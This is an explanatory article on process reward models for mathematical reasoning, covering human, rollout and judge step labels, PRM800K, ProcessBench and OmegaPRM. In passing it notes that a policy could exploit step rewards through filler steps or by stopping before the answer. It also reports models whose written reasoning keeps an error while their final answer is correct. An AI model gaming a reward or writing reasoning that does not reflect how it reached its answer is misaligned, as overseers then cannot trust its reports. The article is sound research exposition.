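# Human, rollout and judge labels for process reward models, and the errors each produces

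## What does a process reward model score, and who labels its training steps?

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning and then stating an answer. A reward model is a second model that gives each solution a numerical score. Developers use the scores to choose among solutions or to train the model that writes them, called the policy. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

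The case for checking steps goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). They trained one policy on final answers alone and another to imitate human-written solutions. The two got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions that reached the right answer, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of the first policy's and 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. A solution that reaches the right answer but contains a wrong step is called a flawed right-answer solution, and checking only the final answer cannot catch it.

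### One solution, scored two ways

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The table condenses a small open model's solution and adds scores we invented to illustrate what a PRM might give. Steps are numbered from 0, as in ProcessBench.

| Step | What the policy wrote | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
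| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | 0.98 |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | 0.95 |
| 2 | Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°). | 0.10 |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | 0.40 |

The identity in step 2 is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. This error leads to an answer of 28 instead of the correct 152. An ORM would give the whole solution a single low score, say 0.06, without showing where the error occurred.

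A process reward model (PRM) scores each step from its prefix, which is the problem plus all the steps up to and including that one. The score for step 2 therefore depends on the problem and steps 0 to 2, but not on step 3. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that an outcome reward model (ORM) computes r = R(p, τ) from a problem p and a full solution τ, while a PRM computes a separate rᵢ from p and the steps τ₁ to τᵢ. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had their PRM predict correctness after the last token of each step, so one pass over the text yields every score. Where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convention, and they trained the policy to start each step on a new line.

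### Choosing solutions and training the policy

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy samples N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with N = 1,860 on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their PRM picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, though the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Best-of-N grading checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning counts as a success.

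The other use is reinforcement learning, where the scores change the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. An ORM gives one reward at the end of the solution, as does a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the final answer against the known one. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used a PRM to give a reward at the end of each step. This raised the open model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 81.8% using an ORM. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned score is still a stand-in for the real goal. Reinforcement learning depends on that score more than selection does, because it moves the policy toward whatever scores well, while selection can only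 pick from what the policy already writes.

Best-of-N requires one number per solution, so the step scores must be combined. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues use the minimum. A third rule uses only the last step's score. For the cosine solution, the product of the four scores is about 0.04, the minimum is 0.10 and the last score is 0.40.

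Reinforcement learning normally uses a sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, write out the standard form before proposing to replace it:

$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,n-t} r_n \big]$$

Here Q_t is the value of step t, meaning the total discounted reward the policy can expect from that step onward. The reward for step t is r_t, the last step is n, and 𝔼 is the average over the ways the policy might continue. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, shrinks later rewards. Cheng and colleagues observe that selection usually takes the minimum reward instead of the sum, so developers test a PRM under one rule and train against it under another.

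These rules treat length differently. For example, a four-step solution might score 0.90 on every step and a ten-step solution 0.95 on every step. The product rule ranks the short one higher, at 0.66 to 0.60, while the minimum rule ranks the long one higher. A plain sum also ranks the long one higher, at 9.5 to 3.6, mostly because it has more steps.

How step scores are combined has had little effect on accuracy in selection, though it does change which solution is selected. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports only small differences between the product and the last score. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) used the same step scores from one PRM to compare the product with the geometric mean, which is the product corrected for length. The two rules picked different solutions on 216 of 500 MATH problems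 but got 372 and 369 answers right.

### The training loss and the first error

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps carry labels, in the simplest case 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Liu and colleagues give the usual loss for a solution of n steps, the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \Big]$$

Here yᵢ is the label of step i and rᵢ is the PRM's score, between 0 and 1. For a step with label 1, only the first term is nonzero, so a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 and a score of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. (Math-Shepherd prints the same sum without its minus sign, evidently by mistake.) Over many examples, the loss pushes the score for a prefix toward the fraction of similar prefixes labeled 1. The formula doesn't define what a label of 1 means, so what the model learns to predict depends on what the labels mean.

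Many datasets label steps only up to the first incorrect one, because the correct label for later steps can be ambiguous. In step 3 of the cosine example, cos(−28°) does equal cos 28°, since cosine is an even function, but the step operates on an expression that should never have appeared. An annotator could defend labeling it correct or incorrect. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the same problem with logical expressions, where a model drops a pair of parentheses and then correctly simplifies the wrong expression. The paper keeps the first incorrect step and discards everything after it.

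Lightman and colleagues also give two practical reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, a person who judges a solution without an answer key has to find its first mistake anyway, so labeling the steps up to that point takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. Second, stopping there keeps the comparison with ORMs fair, because both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one.

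Uesato and colleagues departed from the convention. They asked annotators for the first major mistake, then marked that step and every later one as incorrect, because in their scheme a step counts as correct only if all the steps before it are correct too. This removes the ambiguity, but the later labels no longer distinguish one step from another. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also departs from the convention, because models that produce long reasoning often repair their own mistakes, and labels that stop at the first error miss the repairs. It labels a step wrong if it builds on an error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.

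### How ProcessBench tests a PRM

ProcessBench tests how well models find the first error in a solution. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, took problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because models break paragraphs inconsistently, the team had another model re-divide each solution into logically complete steps. They balanced the 3,400 solutions by final answer, with 200 right and 200 wrong from GSM8K and 500 right and 500 wrong from each of the other three collections.

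Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, with a reference solution at hand. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. The test therefore leans toward errors that experts can agree on. Zheng and colleagues concede that the hardest problems may be under-represented and that some labels are probably still wrong. The annotators also found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions in Omni-MATH.

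Annotators label each solution with the index of its first error, or −1 if it has none. A PRM produces only scores, so the tester takes the first step that scores below a threshold as the PRM's prediction, or −1 if no step does. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5. At that threshold, the invented scores in the table give step 2, which matches the annotators' label. Some PRMs produce scores that are not probabilities, and the tester has to tune the threshold for these. Zheng and colleagues tuned it on the GSM8K part, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the MATH part, so published figures for such models are not always strictly comparable.

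Two accuracies go into the result. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM locates exactly the right step. The other is the share of correct solutions that it passes as free of error. ProcessBench reports their harmonic mean under the name F1, though the ingredients are not the precision and recall that usually go by that name:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot A_{\text{flawed}} \cdot A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{correct}}}$$

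On the GSM8K part, the Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in 32.4% of flawed solutions and passed 91.7% of correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / 124.1 = 47.9, while their ordinary average is about 62. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, and a PRM that passed every solution would score 0 because it would locate no errors. A model's overall score is the average of its F1 on the four parts.

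### Three sources of labels

The oldest source of step labels is people, who read a solution and mark its steps as right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of these labels and released them as PRM800K.

Rollout labels don't require annotators. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given prefix. Each continuation is a rollout, and the label depends on how many rollouts reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd used eight rollouts per step.

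The third source is another language model acting as judge, which is given the problem and the solution and instructed to check each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled 860,000 solutions this way.

Human and judge labels assess the step itself, while a rollout label records how well a completer does when continuing from it, so the two can disagree. A strong completer continuing from step 2 of the cosine solution might notice the false identity, go back and arrive at 152, but step 2 would still be wrong. A weak completer may fail to solve a very hard problem even after a sound first step. The success value of a prefix is the probability that a given completer reaches the right answer from it. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this probability a value model and reserve the name PRM for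 one that judges the current step. Both kinds are commonly called PRMs, though, and both give one number per step and can train on the same loss.

How to combine step scores depends on whether they measure step correctness or the chance of eventual success. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a particular step is correct. Success values all estimate the chance of getting the same final answer right, so they depend on one another and their product has no clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using the last-step score for PRMs trained on rollout labels. In their best-of-8 tests, it beat the product and the minimum for several such models, while the product and the minimum beat it for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

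## What do human step labels record?

Human labels for PRMs go back to experiments on grade-school math by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind. Their annotators used a reference solution to help find the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained false information, or if the policy could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing that step. The second condition depends on what can follow the step, so even a true statement could count as a major mistake if it led to a dead end.

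The training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, all to problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong. At this scale, a PRM trained on the labels did only slightly better than an ORM. When each chose among 96 solutions per problem, 14.1% of the PRM's final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% of the ORM's. The ORM's predictions matched the human labels on 85% of steps, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that, in simple arithmetic, models learn to recognize a correct step more easily than to work out the answer, and they warned against assuming this holds in other domains. They also initialized the PRM with the ORM's weights, which may have made the two models more alike.

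Lightman and colleagues then used about 80 times as many labels on harder problems. Their PRM's lead over the ORM in best-of-N selection grew steadily with N, although the ORM had trained on roughly ten times as many solutions (100 randomly sampled per problem). The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was correct on 72.9% of questions, the ORM's on 63.8% and the most common answer on 61.3%.

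To compare step labels and whole-solution labels on equal terms, Lightman and colleagues had a small policy write up to 200 solutions per problem and used the large PRM in place of human labelers. Reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size, even when the large PRM supplied both. This comparison isolates the value of knowing where an error is, but it doesn't test human judgment directly. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the near-tie in the earlier work, because a few step labels do about as well as many whole-solution labels, and step labels do better as their number grows.

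### How labelers marked PRM800K

Labelers working with the data company Scale produced PRM800K by giving each step of a solution one of three marks. The solutions were to MATH problems, and all came from one policy that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-4. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them toward one method.

| Mark | What it required | Example |
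|---|---|---|
| Positive (+1) | Correct, easy to verify, suited to the steps before it, and some progress toward the solution | Working out 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Neutral (0) | The same, but with little or no progress | Continuing that list when the pattern is already plain |
| Negative (−1) | Anything wrong, unreasonable, off topic or hard to verify, or an obvious dead end | Writing 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000 |

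The last example comes from a 16-step attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps state the goal and propose factoring both numbers. The labeler marked these steps neutral, then marked the third negative because of the false factorization. Labeling stopped there, so the remaining 13 steps have no labels.

Labelers began stopping at the first negative step only after the project's first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels. In that phase, they rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome because solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. Uesato and colleagues had also tried asking annotators to correct the mistaken step, but gave up, partly because they could not easily measure agreement on the corrections.

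For quality control, researchers marked in advance which steps a labeler could reasonably call wrong. Before the second phase, every labeler worked through 30 problems marked this way, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The team mixed another 10 to 20 check problems into each later round to help identify and remove labelers whose quality had slipped. The raw collection holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The usual figure of 800,000 labels, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, excludes the quality-control labels and the steps that labelers couldn't finish.

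### What a good mark means

Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the body of their paper, it marks an ambiguous step, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still valid. In the appendix, it marks a correct and reasonable step that makes no progress. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reuses the data, adopts the second reading and treats neutral steps as error-free but not optimal.

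When scoring solutions, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good. If aᵢ is the mark on step i, and p and τ are the problem and the steps as before, the PRM's score estimates

$$r_i \approx P\big(a_i \ge 0 \,\big|\, p,\ \tau_1,\dots,\tau_i,\ \ a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}\ge 0\big)$$

This is the probability that a labeler would accept step i after accepting every earlier step. It is conditional on the earlier steps because labeling ends at the first negative mark, so the training data contain no step that follows a rejected one. Any score the PRM gives after an error is therefore an extrapolation. The condition also justifies the product rule, because the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that a labeler accepts every step.

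The original marks separate progress from filler, but merging neutral with positive removes this distinction, so the PRM can't learn from a good mark whether a step helps. The merger hardly affected selection. Counting neutral steps as bad instead lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points under the product rule and raised it by 0.2 under the minimum. But that evaluation left out solutions that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens, so it couldn't show what happens when a policy fills its solutions with harmless text.

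Under the labeling instructions, a step that restates an earlier one is also neutral, as is a bare "Good job!". Repetition is negative only when the pattern should obviously have stopped, and each labeler decides when that is. In the powers-of-two example, the switch from positive to neutral could reasonably come anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

The labels also don't penalize a solution for being incomplete until it states an answer. In one worked example from the instructions, the policy tries to solve x² + x = 0. It factors the equation, then writes that if x is not 0 it can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0. Both steps are acceptable, even though the case x = 0 is missing. The last step, "Answer: x = −1", is negative because the solution is incomplete. If the policy had stopped before that step, every label would have been good. This gap matters once a policy is trained with a reward for each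 step.

A negative mark doesn't always mean that the step is false. Labelers were told to spend about 30 seconds verifying a step and to reject it if they would need pencil and paper, so a true but poorly explained step gets the same mark as a false one. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects beyond mathematics, has nearly the same rule and counts a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify.

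Other groups use different rules for what counts as an error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on recent olympiad problems, rejects any step that lacks sufficient support or derives from an earlier error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which studies solutions to very hard physics questions, does not treat a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification is incomplete. Two careful annotators following different rules could therefore give the same step opposite labels, and a PRM trained on either set of labels would learn that set's standard of rigor along with its mathematics.

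### Which solutions the labelers saw

During the second phase, labelers mostly saw what Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which reach a wrong final answer but score highly under the current PRM. Apart from a few that the automatic grader marked wrong by mistake, each contains at least one step that the PRM misjudged, so labeling it should improve the PRM more than labeling an obvious failure. The phase ran in ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between rounds on all the labels collected so far.

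Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection, known as active learning, is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random. They measured this without human labelers:

1. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and had it score 1,000 solutions to each problem.
2. They built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of those left over.
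3. The large PRM labeled the chosen solutions, and new small PRMs trained on those labels.
4. They plotted best-of-500 accuracy against the amount of training data, with and without the selection, and compared the slopes.

The experiment left out a central part of the human labeling project, retraining the small selecting model between rounds. When the team tried this, training became unstable and the results didn't improve. The 2.6 figure therefore comes from a simpler procedure than the one that produced PRM800K, with a model's labels in place of people's.

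Selection also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers. Only 14.2% of its solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of its steps are correct. Because the second phase targeted wrong answers, it mostly excluded solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. This omission may do little harm, since a PRM scores each step using only the prefix, and a false identity looks the same whether or not a later error cancels it. The harm would be greater if errors in right-answer solutions tend to be different and subtler. Uesato and colleagues found some evidence of this in their annotators' disagreements.

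### How often annotators disagree

Uesato and colleagues admitted 21 of 91 candidates as annotators, after a test on solutions whose first mistake three of the researchers had agreed on. They later removed the work of four more, whose agreement with other annotators was below 75%. Among those who remained, two people reading the same training solution agreed on its first mistake 92% of the time. For solutions that reached the right answer, where the question was simply whether every step was correct, they agreed 87% of the time. The two percentages look similar, but they mean very different things once chance agreement is taken out, as Cohen's kappa does:

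$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.915 for locating the first mistake but only 0.34 for solutions with the right answer. Most of those solutions have sound reasoning, so two people who approved nearly everything would agree about 80% of the time without detecting the same errors. Uesato and colleagues explain that the mistake behind a wrong answer is usually fairly clear-cut, while a wrong step in a right-answer solution can be subtle.

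This disagreement affects their results. For the policy trained to imitate human solutions, the 11.4% of right-answer solutions with a wrong step is an average. The share was 4.8% if both annotators had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough. They also print five randomly chosen right-answer solutions that an annotator had marked as flawed. They consider one of these correct, although the annotator had rejected it because of a blank step before the answer.

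No comparable figure seems to exist for PRM800K, and nobody appears to have relabeled a sample to measure its error rate. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from the 75% entry threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. The inference is weak because the threshold was the minimum for admission, and later checks removed some of the labelers who had passed. The screening also tested whether labelers caught wrong steps, whereas most of the labels are on correct ones. The real error rate could therefore be well below 25%. However, a labeler who misses an error in a wrong-answer solution must reject a later step, at the latest the one that states the answer, and every step from the error until the rejected one is then wrongly marked good.

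Newer datasets give a better idea of how hard the task is. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators read each of 3,595 solutions in science and logic. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently read 18 physics solutions. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio, people reviewed labels that two language models had assigned.

| Source | Agreement among people |
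|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | First three annotators unanimous on 48–67% of flawed solutions and 80–96% of correct ones, depending on the problem set |
| Sun and colleagues | All three annotators unanimous on 72–92% of solutions, depending on the subject |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution had an error, and 43% on the exact step |
| *AudioProcessBench* | Over 95% on the position of errors |

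The higher figures come from easier conditions. Two people reached 95% on audio solutions that both language models had labeled identically. Sun and colleagues let annotators who disagreed read one another's reasons and revise their labels, then discarded about 15% of solutions overall. The ProcessBench percentages leave out solutions on which no three annotators ever agreed. ProcessBench's experts were also given reference solutions, because they had hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, while PRM800K's labelers had only the final answer.

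The physics pilot is small, but unlike the other figures, it separates agreement that a solution contains an error from agreement on where the error is. People agreed fairly well that something was wrong but much less on where, and the location is what a step label adds to an outcome label. Many of the disagreements were near misses, since agreement on location rose to 64% when choices one step apart counted as a match. In a training set, a near miss puts the wrong label on a step right beside the first error, where it matters most that the PRM learns to tell good steps from bad ones. The most discussed source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then abandons it.

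### One policy, one subject and a high price

Every solution in PRM800K comes from a single policy and a single problem collection. Step length, phrasing and typical mistakes all reflect that policy, and nobody outside OpenAI can run it to produce more solutions. *StepWiser* (2025) raises a similar objection to human step labels in general, because most of them describe the output of proprietary models. ProcessBench has solutions from a wider range of models, all open, but it is a test set, not a training set. The newer human-labeled collections in olympiad mathematics, science and logic are also test sets, and each contains thousands of solutions at most.

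Human-labeled datasets are small mainly because labeling is expensive. The labeler who stopped at the third step of the greatest-common-factor solution, and rated four alternatives to it, spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on the task. Pandit and colleagues used solutions from frontier models and put them through three rounds of review. Labeling 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step. OpenAI found human labels too expensive for testing how best to collect them, so it had the large PRM do the labeling in the 2.6-fold experiment.

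## What do rollout labels measure?

Wang and colleagues used rollout labels for Math-Shepherd because human step labels cost too much to collect in bulk. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing many games from it. By analogy, they defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They argued that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, so a step that can lead to one is good.

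### From a prefix to a label

The label for step i comes from four operations:

1. Take the prefix that ends at step i.
2. Have the completer sample k continuations, each running to a final answer.
3. Compare each answer with the known one and count the matches, mᵢ.
4. Record the fraction of matches as a soft label, or record whether there was any match as a hard label.

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{m_i}{k}, \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_i \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

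If two of three rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.67 and the hard label is 1.

For Math-Shepherd, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, was the completer, with k = 8. This produced about 170,000 labeled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Wang and colleagues trained on the hard labels because the PRM could then be trained like an ordinary language model, to predict one of two special tokens after each step. They say the tokens mean "has potential" and "no potential", which is more accurate than calling the steps correct and incorrect.

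### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

Labeling every step this way takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts at k = 8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error quickly. They reasoned that a PRM needs labels only up to that error.

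OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error in a solution that ends in a wrong answer. It samples k rollouts from the solution's midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until one step remains. For a solution of M steps, this takes roughly k log₂ M rollouts instead of kM, so 16 steps at k = 8 need about 32 rollouts instead of 128. In one example from the paper, the search samples after steps 4, 6 and 7, gets success fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, and labels step 7 as the first error.

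OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. Each is a complete solution, so the algorithm stores it in a tree and can later search it for an error. It favors rollouts that reach a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success fraction, much as OpenAI's labelers concentrated on convincing wrong-answer solutions. Luo and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran up to 100 searches on each MATH training problem. With the same computing budget, they got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from step-by-step labeling. They kept a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels for training.

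The search is reliable only if every prefix before the first error yields a successful rollout and every prefix containing the error yields none. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real labels violate it. Suppose the error is at step 3 of an eight-step solution, and the completer recovers from it in 30% of rollouts. The rollouts from step 4 will almost certainly include a success. OmegaPRM then marks steps 1 to 4 as correct, including the false step, and searches for the error in steps 5 to 8, which may not contain one.

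### What the fraction estimates

The soft label is an estimate of the success value of the prefix. For a completer C, a problem p with known answer a*, and steps τ₁ to τᵢ, this is

$$V_C(p, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_i) = P_C\big(\text{final answer} = a^* \,\big|\, p, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_i\big)$$

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, write the same quantity as an average over the completer's continuations.

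If the rollouts are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The soft label is then right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_C\,(1 - V_C)}{k}}$$

For a success value of 0.5 and eight rollouts, the standard error is 0.18, so a label of 0.25 or 0.75 would not be unusual. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this sampling error by training a PRM to predict a range of plausible success values instead of matching one noisy fraction. Across four base models, their method improved best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over ordinary training. The method still estimates the success value, which they explicitly use as their definition of a step's quality.

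Sampling error shrinks as k grows. With 800 rollouts, the standard deviation in the example falls below 0.02. But the soft label then converges to V_C, which depends on what the completer does next, while step correctness does not. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls a step logically erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Under that definition, a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the solution continues, although the success value can fall and rise again as steps are added.

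The success fraction can also change while every step is still correct. In OmegaPRM's illustration, it rises from 0.25 after step 4 to 0.5 after step 6, although the algorithm treats both prefixes as correct. It may rise partly because the completer has less work left to do. A soft label below 1 therefore doesn't imply an error. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly why hard labels worked much better than soft ones in their experiments after they filtered out unreliable data. But Wang and colleagues saw little difference between the two, and Luo and colleagues' PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones.

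Adding rollouts affects hard labels differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, give the probability that a prefix receives a hard label of 1:

$$P\big(y_i^{\text{hard}} = 1\big) = 1 - (1 - V_C)^k$$

As k grows, this approaches 1 for any success value above zero. With enough rollouts, the hard label records only whether the completer can ever reach the right answer. The dataset of image problems used in that paper has 3.17 million steps with 16 rollouts each, and the any-success rule marks only 3.57% of the steps as wrong.

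Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of steps at k = 4, but agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to wrong steps being marked good. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. This improvement is plausible for grade-school problems, because a strong completer usually finishes a correct start, so success and correctness nearly coincide. On harder problems, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between rollout and human labels, whatever the completer or number of rollouts.

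### Repaired errors and failed finishes

A wrong step gets a high success value when the completer doesn't build on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) replaces a correct step in the reasoning for a multiple-choice biology question with the claim that the Golgi apparatus is the cell's main site of energy production. The paper describes three possible responses: a model may ignore the claim and continue reasoning about mitochondria, notice the mistake and retract it, or accept the claim and choose the wrong answer. Only the last lowers the false step's success value.

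Xie and colleagues give an example in which the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds the factors 3, 7 and 481, but then treats 481 as prime. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40, not 3 + 481 = 484. A completer that checks the factor can still reach 40, and each rollout that does so counts in favor of the false step. A PRM trained on rollout labels scored that step 0.889.

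Some models repair errors often. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a false arithmetic statement for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6. They inserted the statement into the reasoning of several open models and let the models continue. Qwen3-4B recovered openly from the error on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH problems. These rates may overstate recovery in real labeling, because models may find inserted errors easier to spot than their own. When no error was inserted, Phan and colleagues rarely saw the models recover from a mistake.

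Repairs also make errors harder to locate. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, and generated 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples it shows, success was high at early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The drop shows where the model stopped recovering, which may be several steps after the first error. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that, on problems the completer usually solves, the rollout labels tended to place the first error too late.

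A correct step can also get a low success value because the completer makes a mistake afterward. In an example from Xie and colleagues' paper, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. The rollout-trained PRM scored that step at only 0.403, after giving 0.908 to a similar conversion just before it. Xie and colleagues attribute the low score to the limitations of the model that wrote the rollouts.

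Even when a prefix contains a full solution, the model can still finish with a wrong answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models a first step that contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and a correct conclusion, followed by the word "Alternatively" to prompt them to reconsider. Their accuracy remained below 100%, apparently because they sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

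Completers fail after correct steps most often when the problem is too hard for them. Ding and colleagues measured how often each of four completers solved a ProcessBench problem from the beginning. Rollout labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed the first error too late were concentrated on problems the completer usually solved.

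Luo and colleagues tried to limit both kinds of error by sampling 32 solutions to each problem and dropping problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. But a problem with one right answer in 32 still passes this filter. At that success rate, eight rollouts from a correct first step would all fail 78% of the time.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A rollout can also reach the known answer without repairing the error or reasoning validly. The cosine solution from ProcessBench used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrived at cos 28°. If a rollout applies the same identity again, it turns cos 28° into cos 152° and answers 152, which is correct because the two sign errors cancel. The rollout then counts as a success for the false step.

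The answer checker compares only final answers, so it can't detect when a rollout reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help, because the success rate being estimated includes these rollouts. On multiple-choice questions, the completer can succeed without reasoning at all. If it guessed at random among four options, at least one of eight rollouts would be right about 90% of the time, which would give the step a hard label of 1 even if the step was wrong.

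The experiments by Phan and colleagues include many right answers that the written reasoning doesn't support. DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters openly corrected the inserted error on fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems, but on 55% to 78% they gave the right final answer while the error remained in their reasoning. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Phan and colleagues think these models detect the error internally without writing that down. To test whether the models had memorized the answers, they used newly written problems, and the pattern persisted. An answer checker would mark both these cases and the open corrections as correct.

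This problem probably gets worse as the questions get harder. When Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers, a larger share were flawed on harder questions, as ProcessBench also found. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the completers belonged to the same series, so their rollouts probably contained similar flaws.

### A worked example with eight rollouts

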